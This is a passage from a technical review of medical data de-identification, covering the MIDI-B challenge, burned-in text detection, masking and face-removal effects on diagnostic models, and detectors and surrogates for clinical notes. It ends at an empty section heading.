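In 2024 the National Cancer Institute and two partners held a public contest for de-identification programs, the Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark (MIDI-B). The organisers took real scans that were already de-identified and inserted false names, dates and numbers (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025, *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge*). The programs had to remove these and keep the information that researchers might need. The test set contained 29,660 files from 322 patients. Eighty people registered and ten teams finished, with one attempt each.

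The score was the percentage of required actions that a program carried out correctly. It ranged from 97.91% to 99.93%, but the mix of actions was very uneven:

| Required action | Number |
|---|---|
| Keep harmless text in the header | 254,949 |
| Keep a header field | 121,690 |
| Make sure a header field is not empty | 85,323 |
| Change file codes and keep them consistent | 81,266 |
| Leave an image's pixels unchanged | 29,471 |
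| Remove identifying text from the header | 5,816 |
| Shift a date | 2,306 |
| Keep patient numbers consistent | 429 |
| Hide burned-in text | 15 |
| **Total** | **581,265** |

Hiding burned-in text accounted for 0.0026% of the total score, so a program that hid none of it but did everything else correctly would have scored 99.997%, higher than any of the ten teams.

The winning team, from Mount Sinai, made errors on 11 of the 15 burned-in items. Jiang and colleagues, who came second, made no errors on these items. *A Hybrid AI-based and Rule-based Approach to DICOM De-identification* (Haghiri, 2025) describes a program that also made none, using fixed rules for structured fields and a language model for free text. Pei and colleagues later recalculated the scores with equal weight for each of their ten types of action, and the winning team's score fell to 92.39%.

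| Entry | Original score | Errors on 15 burned-in items | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 99.93% | 11 | 92.39% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 99.92% | 0 | 99.42% |
| Haghiri | 99.91% | 0 | 99.79% |
| Michie and Doran | 97.91% | 8 | 91.95% |

Pei and colleagues warn that there were too few burned-in items to judge how well the programs removed them. Even finding all 15 would be weak evidence of reliability, because a program that misses 18% of such items would still find all 15 about one time in twenty (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

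Every team in the table except Haghiri's used Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, on the pixels. Michie's and Doran's teams combined it with its default OCR program because their rules required them to process data on site. Jiang's team used a Microsoft cloud service for the OCR and added lists of words to keep or remove, based on the practice data. They acknowledge that their program may do worse on other datasets. Knowing that a program uses Presidio is therefore little help in predicting how well a hospital's own version will work.

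Jiang and colleagues also made errors in the headers, on 326 of the 5,816 pieces of identifying text (5.6%). The best team on this measure made errors on 103 (1.8%). In one case, a program deleted the medically useful word "MASS" from "BREAST^ROUTINE for MASS for 311-25-3722" and left the number.

### What a rising score can hide

Michie and Doran came last, mainly because a technical fault kept them from getting feedback on their practice attempts. They later corrected their program and ran it on an updated version of the test, where it scored 99.61%. Yet it missed 17 of the 26 burned-in items, compared with 8 of 15 in the earlier test. It also altered 106 of the 402 images it should have left alone.

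Michie and Doran's program cleaned free text in the header with simple rules, such as deleting whatever followed "for", "by" or "at". It missed only two patient names but often failed to recognise addresses. The failures affected about 1% of the identifying text but could have exposed 21 patients, a number they call unacceptable.

Adding a pair of language models trained to recognise names and places left the number of failures at 46, because the models found parts of an invented address but missed the house number and ZIP code. Adding a different model reduced the failures to 28 but removed more of the harmless text.

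### Finding an image or finding every item

Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues tested pixel cleaning on many more burned-in items. Their first test set, RadPHI-test, had 1,000 images, made up of CT scans, bone scans, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, with up to eight pieces of artificial text on each. The second, MIDI, had 200 images from the challenge's practice data. The team opened these in a standard image viewer, which printed the false header details on top, and saved the result. Some of these images had more than 40 pieces of text.

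The team preferred a combination of their trained locator, EasyOCR, and GPT-4o. They measured its sensitivity at two levels. At *image level*, it succeeded if it found at least one identifier in an image that contained any. At *item level*, it had to find each identifier.

| Test set | Images with identifiers | Identifying items | Image-level sensitivity | Item-level sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
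| RadPHI-test | 779 | 1,550 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| MIDI | 147 | 549 | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| MIDI, revised instructions | 147 | 549 | 100% | 97.8% |

With the original instructions, GPT-4o flagged about 72 harmless items in the MIDI set, many of them study or image numbers. The team told it to treat these as harmless, which reduced the false alarms to about 15. They wrote the new instructions after seeing the errors on the same images, so the improvement may be smaller on new data. Both test sets used invented identifiers. The team also counted hospital and staff names as safe to keep, but Clunie and colleagues recommend removing them unless researchers need them, because they can help identify a patient.

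Presidio, which the team ran for comparison on RadPHI-test, had a sensitivity of 66% at image level and 30% at item level.

To see why the two measures differ, suppose an image contains ten identifiers and the program finds each with a probability of 0.96, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is almost exactly 100%. The chance that it finds all ten is much lower:

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

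About a third of such images would still show an identifier after cleaning. The share of fully clean images depends heavily on how many identifiers each one has:

| Chance of finding each item | 1 item | 10 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 96% | 66% | 29% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 82% | 55% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Real errors are probably not independent, because a program may miss several items on the same image if the print is tiny. That would leave more of the other images free of identifiers. The MIDI images also had fewer than four identifiers each on average. With the original instructions, the program missed about 20 items, so as many as 20 of the 147 images could still have shown an identifier, but the image-level sensitivity corresponded to an average of only 0.2 missed images.

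To decide whether to release images, a hospital needs to know the share with no identifier left after cleaning. The share of patients whose images are all clean is more useful, since one leftover name is enough to identify someone. If a patient has five images and each independently has a 66% chance of being clean, the chance that all five are clean is only 13%. Image-level sensitivity is enough if a person removes the remaining text from every image the program flags or the hospital discards those images.

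*Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines* (Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues, 2025) repeated the item-level test on a larger MIDI set of 550 images with 1,428 identifying items. With EasyOCR reading the text, sensitivity was 98.5% for GPT-4o and 98.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both run in the cloud, and 85.8% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model run on the team's own hardware. Having the models also read the text did not help on these images. They could misread very small print, for example turning the date 20160730 into 28168730, which no longer looks like a date. Newer models may do better.

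### Checking the result by hand

Michie and Doran have found no easy alternative to having a person look at every image, even if only briefly. A person can notice things that text detection may miss, such as a necklace with a name on it or the serial number of a pacemaker. A reviewer who sees only the text that a program has flagged can correct its false alarms but won't find the identifiers it missed. One team in the MIDI-B challenge suggested having the program estimate how likely each piece of text is to be an identifier, so that a reviewer can also check borderline text that the program left in.

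Clunie and colleagues accept checking only a sample of images if a documented risk assessment determines its size. The sample has to come from all the cleaned images, including those in which the program found nothing. If a reviewer checks 300 images at random and finds no identifiers, up to about 1% of the collection could still contain one, or 300 images in a release of 30,000. At that rate, a random sample of 300 would miss every affected image about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

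## What masking, cropping and face removal leave behind

Black boxes, called *masks*, can hide the name and record number in the corner of our patient's X-ray. A network can still detect the position, size and number of the masks. These depend on the machine that printed the text, so they can reveal the scanner, ward or hospital. Larger masks, such as those that hide a patient's face, can leave similar traces and may also remove anatomy that a model needs.

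### Black boxes as signals

Suppose a hospital has two X-ray machines. The portable machine on the wards prints two lines of text at the top left of the image, and the machine in the emergency department prints one line at the bottom right. A program covers all the text.

| Boxes on the X-ray | X-rays | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Two, top left (wards) | 100 | 40 |
| One, bottom right (emergency) | 100 | 10 |

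A model that uses only the boxes gives every ward X-ray a score of 0.40 and every emergency X-ray a score of 0.10. Its AUC, calculated as for hospitals A and B, is 0.70. A model that recognised the ward machine by its printed text would have the same AUC, so covering the text protected the patients' names without removing the shortcut.

A developer can test for this before training a diagnostic model:

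1. Copy each image, making the covered pixels white and all the others black.
2. Split the copies by patient into a training set and a test set.
3. Train one small network on the copies to predict the diagnosis, and another to predict the hospital or ward.
4. Repeat with shuffled labels to see what scores arise by chance.

If the networks clearly beat the shuffled version, the masks contain information that a diagnostic model could use. The developer can test whether a particular model uses it by drawing the ward machine's boxes on emergency X-rays, away from the lungs, and checking whether the pneumonia scores rise.

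Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network to recognise ten kinds of everyday object from black-and-white masks alone. The masks marked the pixels in small photographs that had mattered most to an earlier classifier. The network was correct almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs and 10% for guessing. Such masks depend on what is in the picture, so they probably reveal much more than a rectangle over a name does.

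Their analysis also explains why the filling matters. Let C be the label, M the mask and X the image after filling. I(X;C) is the *mutual information* between X and C, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, and a vertical bar means "when we already know". Then:

I(X;C) = I(X;C | M) + I(M;C) − I(M;C | X)

The first term on the right is the information the image gives about the label beyond what the mask gives. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information about the label that the mask would add to the filled image. If the fill is a solid colour found nowhere else in the image, anyone can recover the mask from the filled image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

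Rong and colleagues tried to hide the masks by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. A network trained to spot replaced pixels made almost no errors when the filling was a fixed colour, but many more when it was blended. Blending may not solve the problem completely, since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring the importance maps behind the masks still changed the results in most comparisons, which suggests that the masks' shape still had an effect.

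A simpler remedy is to cover the same areas on every image, in this case both corners. The mask is then identical for all patients, so I(M;C) is zero. This covers a little more of each image, and a model may still recognise the scanner from the rest. Zech's team found that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital.

### Diagnosis with the anatomy hidden

Researchers also use masks to look for shortcuts. They hide the part of the image that a doctor would need and see whether a network can still make the diagnosis.

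Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested whether networks could detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with the lesion hidden. They first blacked out each lesion but left its outline visible. Because an irregular border is a sign of melanoma, they then covered the lesion with a rectangle. The rectangle still revealed the lesion's size, so they finally enlarged every box to at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image. Networks trained and tested on these last images still had AUCs above 0.67, the score of 157 German dermatologists on a different set of complete images. With entirely black images, the AUC was 0.50, which is chance level.

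Bissoto and colleagues blame marks and other artefacts in the remaining skin. But the boxes were also slightly informative, because they followed the lesion's position and were larger for the largest lesions. Training a network on the boxes alone would have separated the two explanations.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, ran a broader test on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public dataset. The networks had to detect five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, pneumothorax, collapsed lung tissue, and fluid around the lungs. The team trained a separate network on each of five versions of the images:

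- the complete X-ray
- the X-ray with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the X-ray with a black rectangle over the lungs
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle containing the lungs

When the training and test images were masked in the same way, the models could still detect disease under every type of masking. The AUC for fluid around the lungs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. When a rectangle hid the lungs and much of the chest, the lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three facts do not account for the result.

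Some of the remaining information could have been medically relevant. For example, blacking out the lungs along their outline leaves the heart visible, and fluid may lie outside the outline. The team therefore showed a radiology resident X-rays with the lungs hidden by either method. The resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart. The test was small, and its only reader did not know the direction of the X-ray, but it suggests that the networks mostly used information a doctor would not.

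Networks trained on complete X-rays did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images showing only the lungs. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it appears, because an X-ray with the lungs blacked out looks more like the training images than lungs on a black background do.

The second task was to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors examine the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare its width with that of the hollow at its centre. Here the networks failed when the disc was missing:

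| Training and test images | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Complete photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut out along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only the rectangle containing the disc | 0.64 |
| Disc blacked out along its outline | 0.58 |
| Disc hidden by a rectangle | 0.44 |

Despite these results, the networks could still be using the wrong feature of the disc, such as its overall size, which is not a sign of glaucoma. Sourget and colleagues took the network trained on cut-out discs and slightly enlarged the visible area in the test images of either the healthy eyes or the eyes with glaucoma, but not both. The AUC reached 1.0, so the network had evidently learned to use the size of the cut-out.

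Hiding the lungs in the chest X-rays exposed useful information elsewhere in the image. Hiding the region that doctors examine in the eye photographs could not expose the shortcut, because the shortcut was in that region. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that relies on it could do worse for groups with few patients in the training data.

The team also tested the chest networks on 22,004 NIH X-rays. Networks trained on X-rays with the lungs masked had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, and those trained on complete images had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72. Shortcuts that work only in PadChest would produce this pattern. But all the NIH test images were complete, so the networks trained on masked X-rays were also tested on a kind of image that was not in their training data.

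### Keeping only the lungs

If the area around the lungs contains shortcuts, a developer might remove it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) compared two ways of doing so. Masking blacked out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cut the image to a rectangle containing both lungs, which kept the heart and avoided an artificial edge between the blacked-out area and the tissue.

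They trained diagnostic networks on 34,400 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset, and tested them on 1,430 other X-rays from the same source (internal) and 51,627 from CheXpert (external). To measure how well the networks encoded race, they froze each one and trained a probe on its features. The figures are average AUCs over five training runs.

| Images | Race, internal | Race, external | Diagnosis, internal | Diagnosis, external |
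|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropped | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |

On the external data, cropping reduced race prediction about half as much as masking did, but it reduced diagnostic performance less than a tenth as much. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce the risk of racial shortcuts without worsening diagnosis.

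Neither method clearly changed race prediction in the internal results, which limits that claim. The researchers trained the probe on MIMIC-CXR and used CheXpert only for testing. The probe's lower score on CheXpert may therefore mean that the cues it learned transferred poorly, not that the features contained less information about race. Training a probe on CheXpert could help distinguish these explanations.

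A probe also does not show whether the diagnosis depended on race. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups measures unequal performance more directly. On CheXpert, it was 0.078 with unchanged images, 0.079 with masking and 0.068 with cropping. Masking reduced race prediction the most but did not narrow this gap.

### Filling the gap with generated tissue

Another approach is *inpainting*, which replaces the covered area with plausible image content. *From Redaction to Restoration* tests a program that finds all the text in an image, covers it with black boxes and inpaints the boxes. The researchers added invented names, addresses and numbers to 29,876 medical images, so they knew where the text was and what it covered.

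The program's masks had a sensitivity of 0.939 and a precision of 0.854, meaning that about 15% of what they covered was not text. A mask can also leave the last few letters of a surname showing. The program saves the text it removes to a separate file so that researchers can recover useful details, such as the heart rate on an ultrasound image. A hospital would have to remove any identifiers from that file before sharing it.

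The team compared two ways of filling the boxes: a simple method that spreads the surrounding pixel values inwards, and Stable Diffusion 2, a general image generator not further trained on medical images. The simple method preserved the original structure better, scoring 0.96 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, against 0.83 for the generator, but the simple method's average pixel error was slightly larger. The researchers warn that a high similarity score does not guarantee that medically important details are correct. Any tissue the generator draws is a guess, and if a box overlapped the lung, the filling could hide a small abnormality or create a false one.

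The team checked whether the filled images were still useful by having a network classify them as MRI, CT, X-ray or ultrasound. It scored 0.998 or 0.999 with every filling method. This is a weak test of diagnostic value, because the type of scan is obvious from almost any part of the image. A network could still recognise a chest X-ray if the filling had erased a tumour. The team acknowledges that harder clinical tasks might give different results.

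They also argue that black boxes encourage shortcuts and that inpainting prevents this, but they measured neither effect. They trained no diagnostic model on the filled images and did not run the scan-type test on images with plain black boxes. The test for black boxes would also work on the filled images, with a network trained to predict the hospital from the filled patches alone.

### Removing faces from head scans

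Free software can combine the thin slices of a head scan into a three-dimensional picture of the patient's face. HIPAA's list covers images comparable to full-face photographs, so researchers remove or alter the face before sharing a scan, which is called *defacing*. Jeong, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *De-Identification of Facial Features in Magnetic Resonance Images*, wrote a program that blurs the skin around the eyes, deletes the nose and fills the ears with random noise. They chose noise because blanking an ear can leave its outline visible against the faint noise of the surrounding air.

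Microsoft's face detection service found a face in 46 of 48 scans before this treatment and in none afterwards. The service only checked whether a face was present, so this result does not rule out that someone could recognise the patients. *How much of a face is a face* reports that, in ordinary photographs, the traditional black bar over a patient's eyes gives limited protection against reconstruction by generative AI, and that hiding the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth together works significantly better.

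Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing privacy and performance*, measured how much defacing reduces a model's performance. They ran three defacing tools on 600 head scans: 200 MRI scans of patients with enlarged ventricles (fluid spaces in the brain), 200 of patients with brain tumours, and 200 emergency CT scans. QuickShear cuts off everything in front of a flat plane, PyDeface removes the face using a template, and mri_reface replaces the face with an average one.

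| | Original | QuickShear | PyDeface | mri_reface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face still partly visible | – | 14–19% | 5–10% | 0% |
| Other tissue removed or altered by mistake | – | 5–8% | 3–4% | 0% |
| Accuracy of ventricle outlines (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Correct answers about tumours, slices chosen by a program | 38.8% | 28.4% | 29.1% | 34.7% |
| Correct answers about tumours, slices chosen by a radiologist | 55.9% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 55.1% |
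| Doctors' rating of AI-written CT reports (1 to 6) | 4.75 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.35 |

According to the abstract, mri_reface comes within 3–5% of the original data. That matches the results for the ventricle outlines, but the doctors' ratings of the reports fell by half. An automatic score based on shared phrases fell only from 0.12 to 0.11, so it did not reflect most of the loss in quality that the doctors saw. The three doctors, who did not know which images each report came from, all rated the reports from original scans far higher, although one slightly preferred PyDeface to mri_reface.

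Defacing had less effect on the ratio of ventricle width to skull width, which doctors use to diagnose enlarged ventricles. The average ratio was 0.366 on the original scans and between 0.357 and 0.371 after defacing. Individual patients' ratios changed by about 0.02 on average. Some of this change may be measurement error, because a neurologist measured the widths by hand and rechecked them only if two readings differed by more than 5%, or about 0.02.

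Face removal can do more damage when the organs of interest are close to the face. *Segmentation stability of human head and neck cancer* describes models that outline the organs doctors try to spare during radiotherapy. A model trained and tested on original MRI scans scored 0.760 for overlap with the correct outlines.

| Defacing tool | Trained on defaced scans, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on defaced scans |
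|---|---|---|
| mask_face | 0.742 | 0.673 |
| fsl_deface | 0.736 | 0.693 |
| PyDeface | 0.449 | 0.406 |

With the first two tools, training on defaced scans reduced performance on the original scans only slightly. Performance fell more when a model trained on intact scans was tested on defaced ones. A developer who tests a model only on a defaced public dataset could therefore underestimate how well it would work in a hospital.

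Distorting a face may do less damage than deleting it. Uchida, Kin and colleagues (2023), in *De-Identification Technique with Facial Deformation in Head CT Images*, placed 400 points by hand on each of 119 patients' faces and moved them to match the face of another patient with very different features around the eyes. Software still detected a face in every scan, but its confidence score for a match with the original patient was always below 90 out of 100. A model that outlined the inside of the skull did equally well on 19 test scans before and after the change. This was a fairly easy test, because the method leaves tissue more than about 22 millimetres from the points almost unchanged.

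The face can contain medical information. Vanderbilt University's *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI* (2025) describes an attempt to predict the density of patients' muscles from head scans. Predictions for the shin muscle were statistically significant with the original scans but not with any of the defaced versions. The researchers, who also rebuilt faces from defaced scans, suggest sharing only the brain, with the skull and everything outside it removed. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable for models trained and tested entirely on such images, but the resulting scans can't be used to study the eye sockets, sinuses or scalp.

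Results also vary between tools that delete the face. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which PyFaceWipe, one of these tools, preserved measurements of brain volume well, and they caution against assuming that face replacement is always better. They recommend that anyone releasing head scans name the defacing tool and its version. Using the same tool on the whole collection also makes sense, because if one hospital cuts faces off along a plane and another replaces them, a network can tell the hospitals apart by that difference, just as it could by the black boxes on an X-ray.

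## Finding and replacing identifiers in clinical notes

The written report that accompanies our patient's X-ray has no field labelled "Patient's Name". Her surname can turn up anywhere in the text, misspelled or cut down to initials, and "May" could be a month or a relative. De-identifying the report takes four steps:

1. Run one or more detectors, programs that mark each span of text that could identify someone.
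2. Decide how many detectors must mark a span before the program removes it.
3. Replace each removed span with a placeholder, such as [PERSON], or with a surrogate, a realistic false value.
4. Test the result on a sample of the hospital's own notes.

### How each kind of detector fails

Rules search for fixed patterns, such as the digits of a phone number, or for words on a list. They miss identifiers that staff write in an unexpected form. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, used 100 notes from the cancer service of Texas Children's Hospital, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Patterns alone found 57.4% of them, and 96.4% of the spans they removed were identifiers (the precision). The team also ran TiDE, a Stanford program that combines patterns with other methods,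 without the list of known patient details that it normally uses. It found every record number but only 47.9% of the phone numbers, many of which were pager codes or internal extensions.

Trained taggers are neural networks that learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. They can miss names unlike those in their training data. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a tagger called BERT on 1,000 US discharge summaries, and it found 99% of the identifiers in similar notes. When they swapped in names, addresses and phone numbers typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers, it found only 75% to 83%, so patients from these groups would have had less protection. Training on identifiers from all five languages and several varieties of English raised the share found to above 99%. The share was still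 at least 98% for these five languages when the training data left out the one being tested.

Large language models need only written instructions and handle unfamiliar names better. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, found at least 95% of the identifiers in each of the five languages. But a quarter of what it removed from the ordinary US notes was not identifying information, and it processed about 10 words a second, compared with BERT's 2,048. Language models can also leave off the end of a note or add text that was not in the original.

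Asking a model to check its own work can make the results worse. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, had Google's Gemma 4 review the identifiers it had listed. The model rejected so many real ones that sensitivity fell by 24.6 percentage points, while precision rose by only 3.3 points. Palacios and colleagues tested 14 setups that used several models or repeated passes, and none balanced sensitivity and precision better overall than a single pass with good instructions.

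### Combining detectors

Suppose two detectors each find 90% of names and wrongly mark 2% of harmless words, and their errors are independent.

| The program removes a word if | Names removed | Harmless words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector marks it (union) | 99% | 4% |
| Both detectors mark it (intersection) | 81% | 0.04% |

Real detectors tend to miss some of the same identifiers. On Burkin's practice notes, Gemma 4 found 95.6% of identifiers and a trained tagger found 87.0%. If their errors had been independent, the two together would have found 99.4%, but they found 98.7%. The tagger caught 19 of the 23 place names that Gemma 4 had missed, but adding it lowered precision from 87.6% to 57.1%.

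Burkin then compared DeidSharp, a free toolkit that runs on a hospital's own computer, with existing programs. The test used 889 identifiers in nursing notes and 29,023 in discharge summaries.

| Program | Nursing notes: sensitivity | Precision | Discharge summaries: sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp with Gemma 4 and a tagger | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| DeidSharp with Gemma 4 only | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
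| deid (rules) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Philter (rules) | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| Stanford/Penn (tagger) | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |

No program was best on both collections. The developers of deid had built it on the same nursing notes, with matching lists of names and places. The discharge summaries had already been de-identified, so Burkin filled the gaps with invented identifiers. The Stanford/Penn tagger found only 41% of the names that Burkin had used to fill gaps of unclear type, but over 99% of the other identifiers. The sensitivity figures also overstate how much identifying text the programs removed, because an identifier counted as found if a program removed any part of it. Philter removed at least part of 99.4% of the identifiers in the summaries, but only 83.3% of their characters.

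DeidSharp returns nothing if any detector crashes. Otherwise a hospital could mistake a failed search for a note without identifiers.

### What happens when detectors miss names

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, tested 15 detectors on medical letters and three other kinds of text. They produced three versions of every document: one unchanged, one with identifiers replaced by surrogates, and one with placeholders in the same positions. They recommend using the union of 13 detectors, leaving out two language models that were much slower and did not improve detection.

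| Documents | Sensitivity for people's names | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 400 German hospital discharge letters | 0.9998 | 0.8686 |
| 1,268 English court judgments | 0.9958 | 0.8504 |
| 5,994 news and other texts (English, Chinese, Arabic) | 0.9352 | 0.9318 |
| 58,636 emails from the US company Enron | 0.9906 | 0.6235 |

In the discharge letters, the program missed only one of 2,800 mentions of a person, but it also replaced about 13% of the harmless words. Of the 270 patients, 13.3% still had at least one identifier in their letters of a type the program was meant to replace. The names were artificial, because the team had inserted them into letters that were already de-identified. Dates stayed unchanged and did not count towards the score, so a real release would need to shift them as well.

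The team used the emails to test whether an attacker could still link a replaced name to the right person. For each mention, the attacker compared the surrounding words with those around mentions of 3,697 people in other emails and picked the closest match. The match was correct 72% of the time in the original emails and 0.93% of the time after replacement. An attacker who could train on known examples reached 3.94%, far above the 0.03% expected from guessing.

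The same test is of little use for the discharge letters, because the attacker was correct only 2.73% of the time even before any replacement. Accuracy was this low because over half the people appeared in only one letter and the letters all used similar wording.

Maier and colleagues then changed how many detectors had to agree before the program replaced a name in the emails:

| Rule | Sensitivity for people's names | Names left in the text | Correct links |
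|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 13 detectors | 0.9906 | 152 | 0.93% |
| At least two | 0.8310 | 1,816 | 5.09% |
| All of them | 0.0443 | not reported | 25.51% |

Requiring a second detector to agree leaves in place every name that only one detector found. This requirement left 12 times as many names in the text and made linking more than five times as successful, probably because the remaining names were distinctive words that the attacker could match.

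A different attack tried to match the most common surrogates to the most common real names on a public list, but it identified nobody. The names it got right were ones the detectors had missed. In *The Text Beside the Image*, a newsletter article about the study, Maier (2026) concludes that hospitals should "spend on recall, not on cleverer replacement".

The damage the union does depends on the text. It altered 38% of the harmless words in the emails, which could make the emails useless for some research. In the discharge letters, the union of all 15 detectors lowered the score of a program that extracts medications by only 0.020, but this is weak reassurance because the program scored just 0.371 on the original letters.

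### Surrogates and placeholders

Suppose our patient is called Ms Carter, and the detectors miss her daughter's name.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Dr Lopez saw Ms Carter. Her daughter Denise will drive her home. |
| Placeholders | Dr [PERSON] saw Ms [PERSON]. Her daughter Denise will drive her home. |
| Surrogates | Dr Patel saw Ms Hughes. Her daughter Denise will drive her home. |

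If a detector misses the name Denise in a note, readers can tell it is real when the other names have been replaced with placeholders, but not when they have been replaced with realistic invented names, called surrogates. *Hiding in plain sight* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea on 81 notes with three readers, and about 90% of the missed identifiers stayed hidden. If detectors find 95% of identifiers and surrogates hide 90% of the rest, 0.5% are exposed.

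Later results were less favourable. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which about 70% of the real identifiers left in the notes stayed hidden from human readers, but attackers using machine learning could expose about two-thirds of them.

Most programs always give a patient the same surrogate. If a program changes nine of ten mentions of Ms Carter to "Hughes", the remaining "Carter" stands out. Osborne and colleagues instead keep the previous surrogate half the time and draw a new one otherwise, so the note contains several names and "Carter" looks like another surrogate. In their simulation of a detector that misses 0.1% of identifiers, the share of notes that exposed someone fell from 27.1% with a constant surrogate to 0.1% with changing ones. The 27.1% is probably too high, because the simulation treated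 every missed identifier as exposed when the surrogate was constant, although a reader might take "Carter" for a relative.

Patients are harder to follow through their records when their surrogates change between documents. Maier and colleagues therefore tried to give each person the same surrogate in every document. In the emails, 37.7% of people still received different surrogates in different documents, because the program treated variants such as "Weber" and "Kay Weber" as separate names.

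The better choice also depends on what researchers want to do with the notes. Software that looks for names can recognise surrogates but not placeholders. When the task was sorting parts of a discharge letter by topic, placeholders lowered the score of 0.749 by 0.038, and surrogates lowered it by 0.072. Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* that neither method changed the accuracy of diagnosis classification by more than one point. But replacing ages at random lowered accuracy in identifying a patient's age group by 14 to 23 points. The researchers work for a company that sells de-identification software, and its product replaced only 52% of the identifiers in Spanish case reports and 78% in a set of clinical queries.

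Surrogates can also preserve or distort clues to protected attributes. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* (2023) describes a system that matched surrogate names to patients' gender but not their ethnicity. Replacing a woman's name with another woman's leaves a clue to her sex, and a surname from another ethnic group could mislead a model about her ethnicity. The rest of the note may still reveal her sex and ethnicity.

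Surrogates may seem to protect against language models better than they do. Maier and colleagues gave a model ten candidate names and asked which one belonged in a court judgment. It was correct 34% of the time with placeholders and 11% with surrogates, compared with 10% for guessing. The team suspects that the model had memorized the published judgments and that the false names led to wrong answers. But an attacker who knows the method can replace the surrogates with placeholders and recover the placeholder version. With the discharge letters, which are not freely available, the model did no better than chance on either version.

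### Local names and incomplete reference labels

A detector that works well elsewhere may miss a hospital's own abbreviations. Palacios and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the eighteen HIPAA categories, and it missed 211 of the 5,322 identifiers. Of the missed identifiers, 61 were specific to the hospital, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital and the building name "Mark Wallace Tower". The researchers count such names as PHI because a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a child.

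Adding these kinds of identifier to the instructions recovered 48 of the 61. It also reduced precision from 88.1% to 80.7%, which rose to 82.9% when the instructions included examples of text to keep. The team wrote the new instructions after studying errors in the same 100 notes, so the benefit may be smaller on other notes.

The language models had also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as false alarms. An expert reviewed 49 of them, and all 49 were genuine identifiers. The team then corrected the labels in the ten notes where the models and annotators disagreed most, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. With the original instructions, the model had found 97.2% of the 1,531 but almost none of the 227:

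(0.972 × 1,531) / (1,531 + 227) ≈ 0.847

Its sensitivity on these notes therefore fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, although its output had not changed. When the instructions included the hospital's own terms, sensitivity was 98.0%.

The ten notes were the worst cases, so the fall across all the hospital's notes would probably be smaller. But the corrected labels may still be incomplete, because the team added only terms that a model had flagged. The labels for Burkin's discharge summaries have a similar limitation, since they include only what an earlier de-identification program had found.

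Published scores can therefore make a detector look safer than it is and penalise a better one for finding identifiers that the annotators missed. A hospital testing its own notes should first ask staff for local abbreviations, building names and phone formats. Reviewers should check apparent false alarms before treating them as errors. As with images, they should also read notes in which the detector found nothing, and count the patients whose notes still contain identifiers.

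### Clinical information lost in redaction

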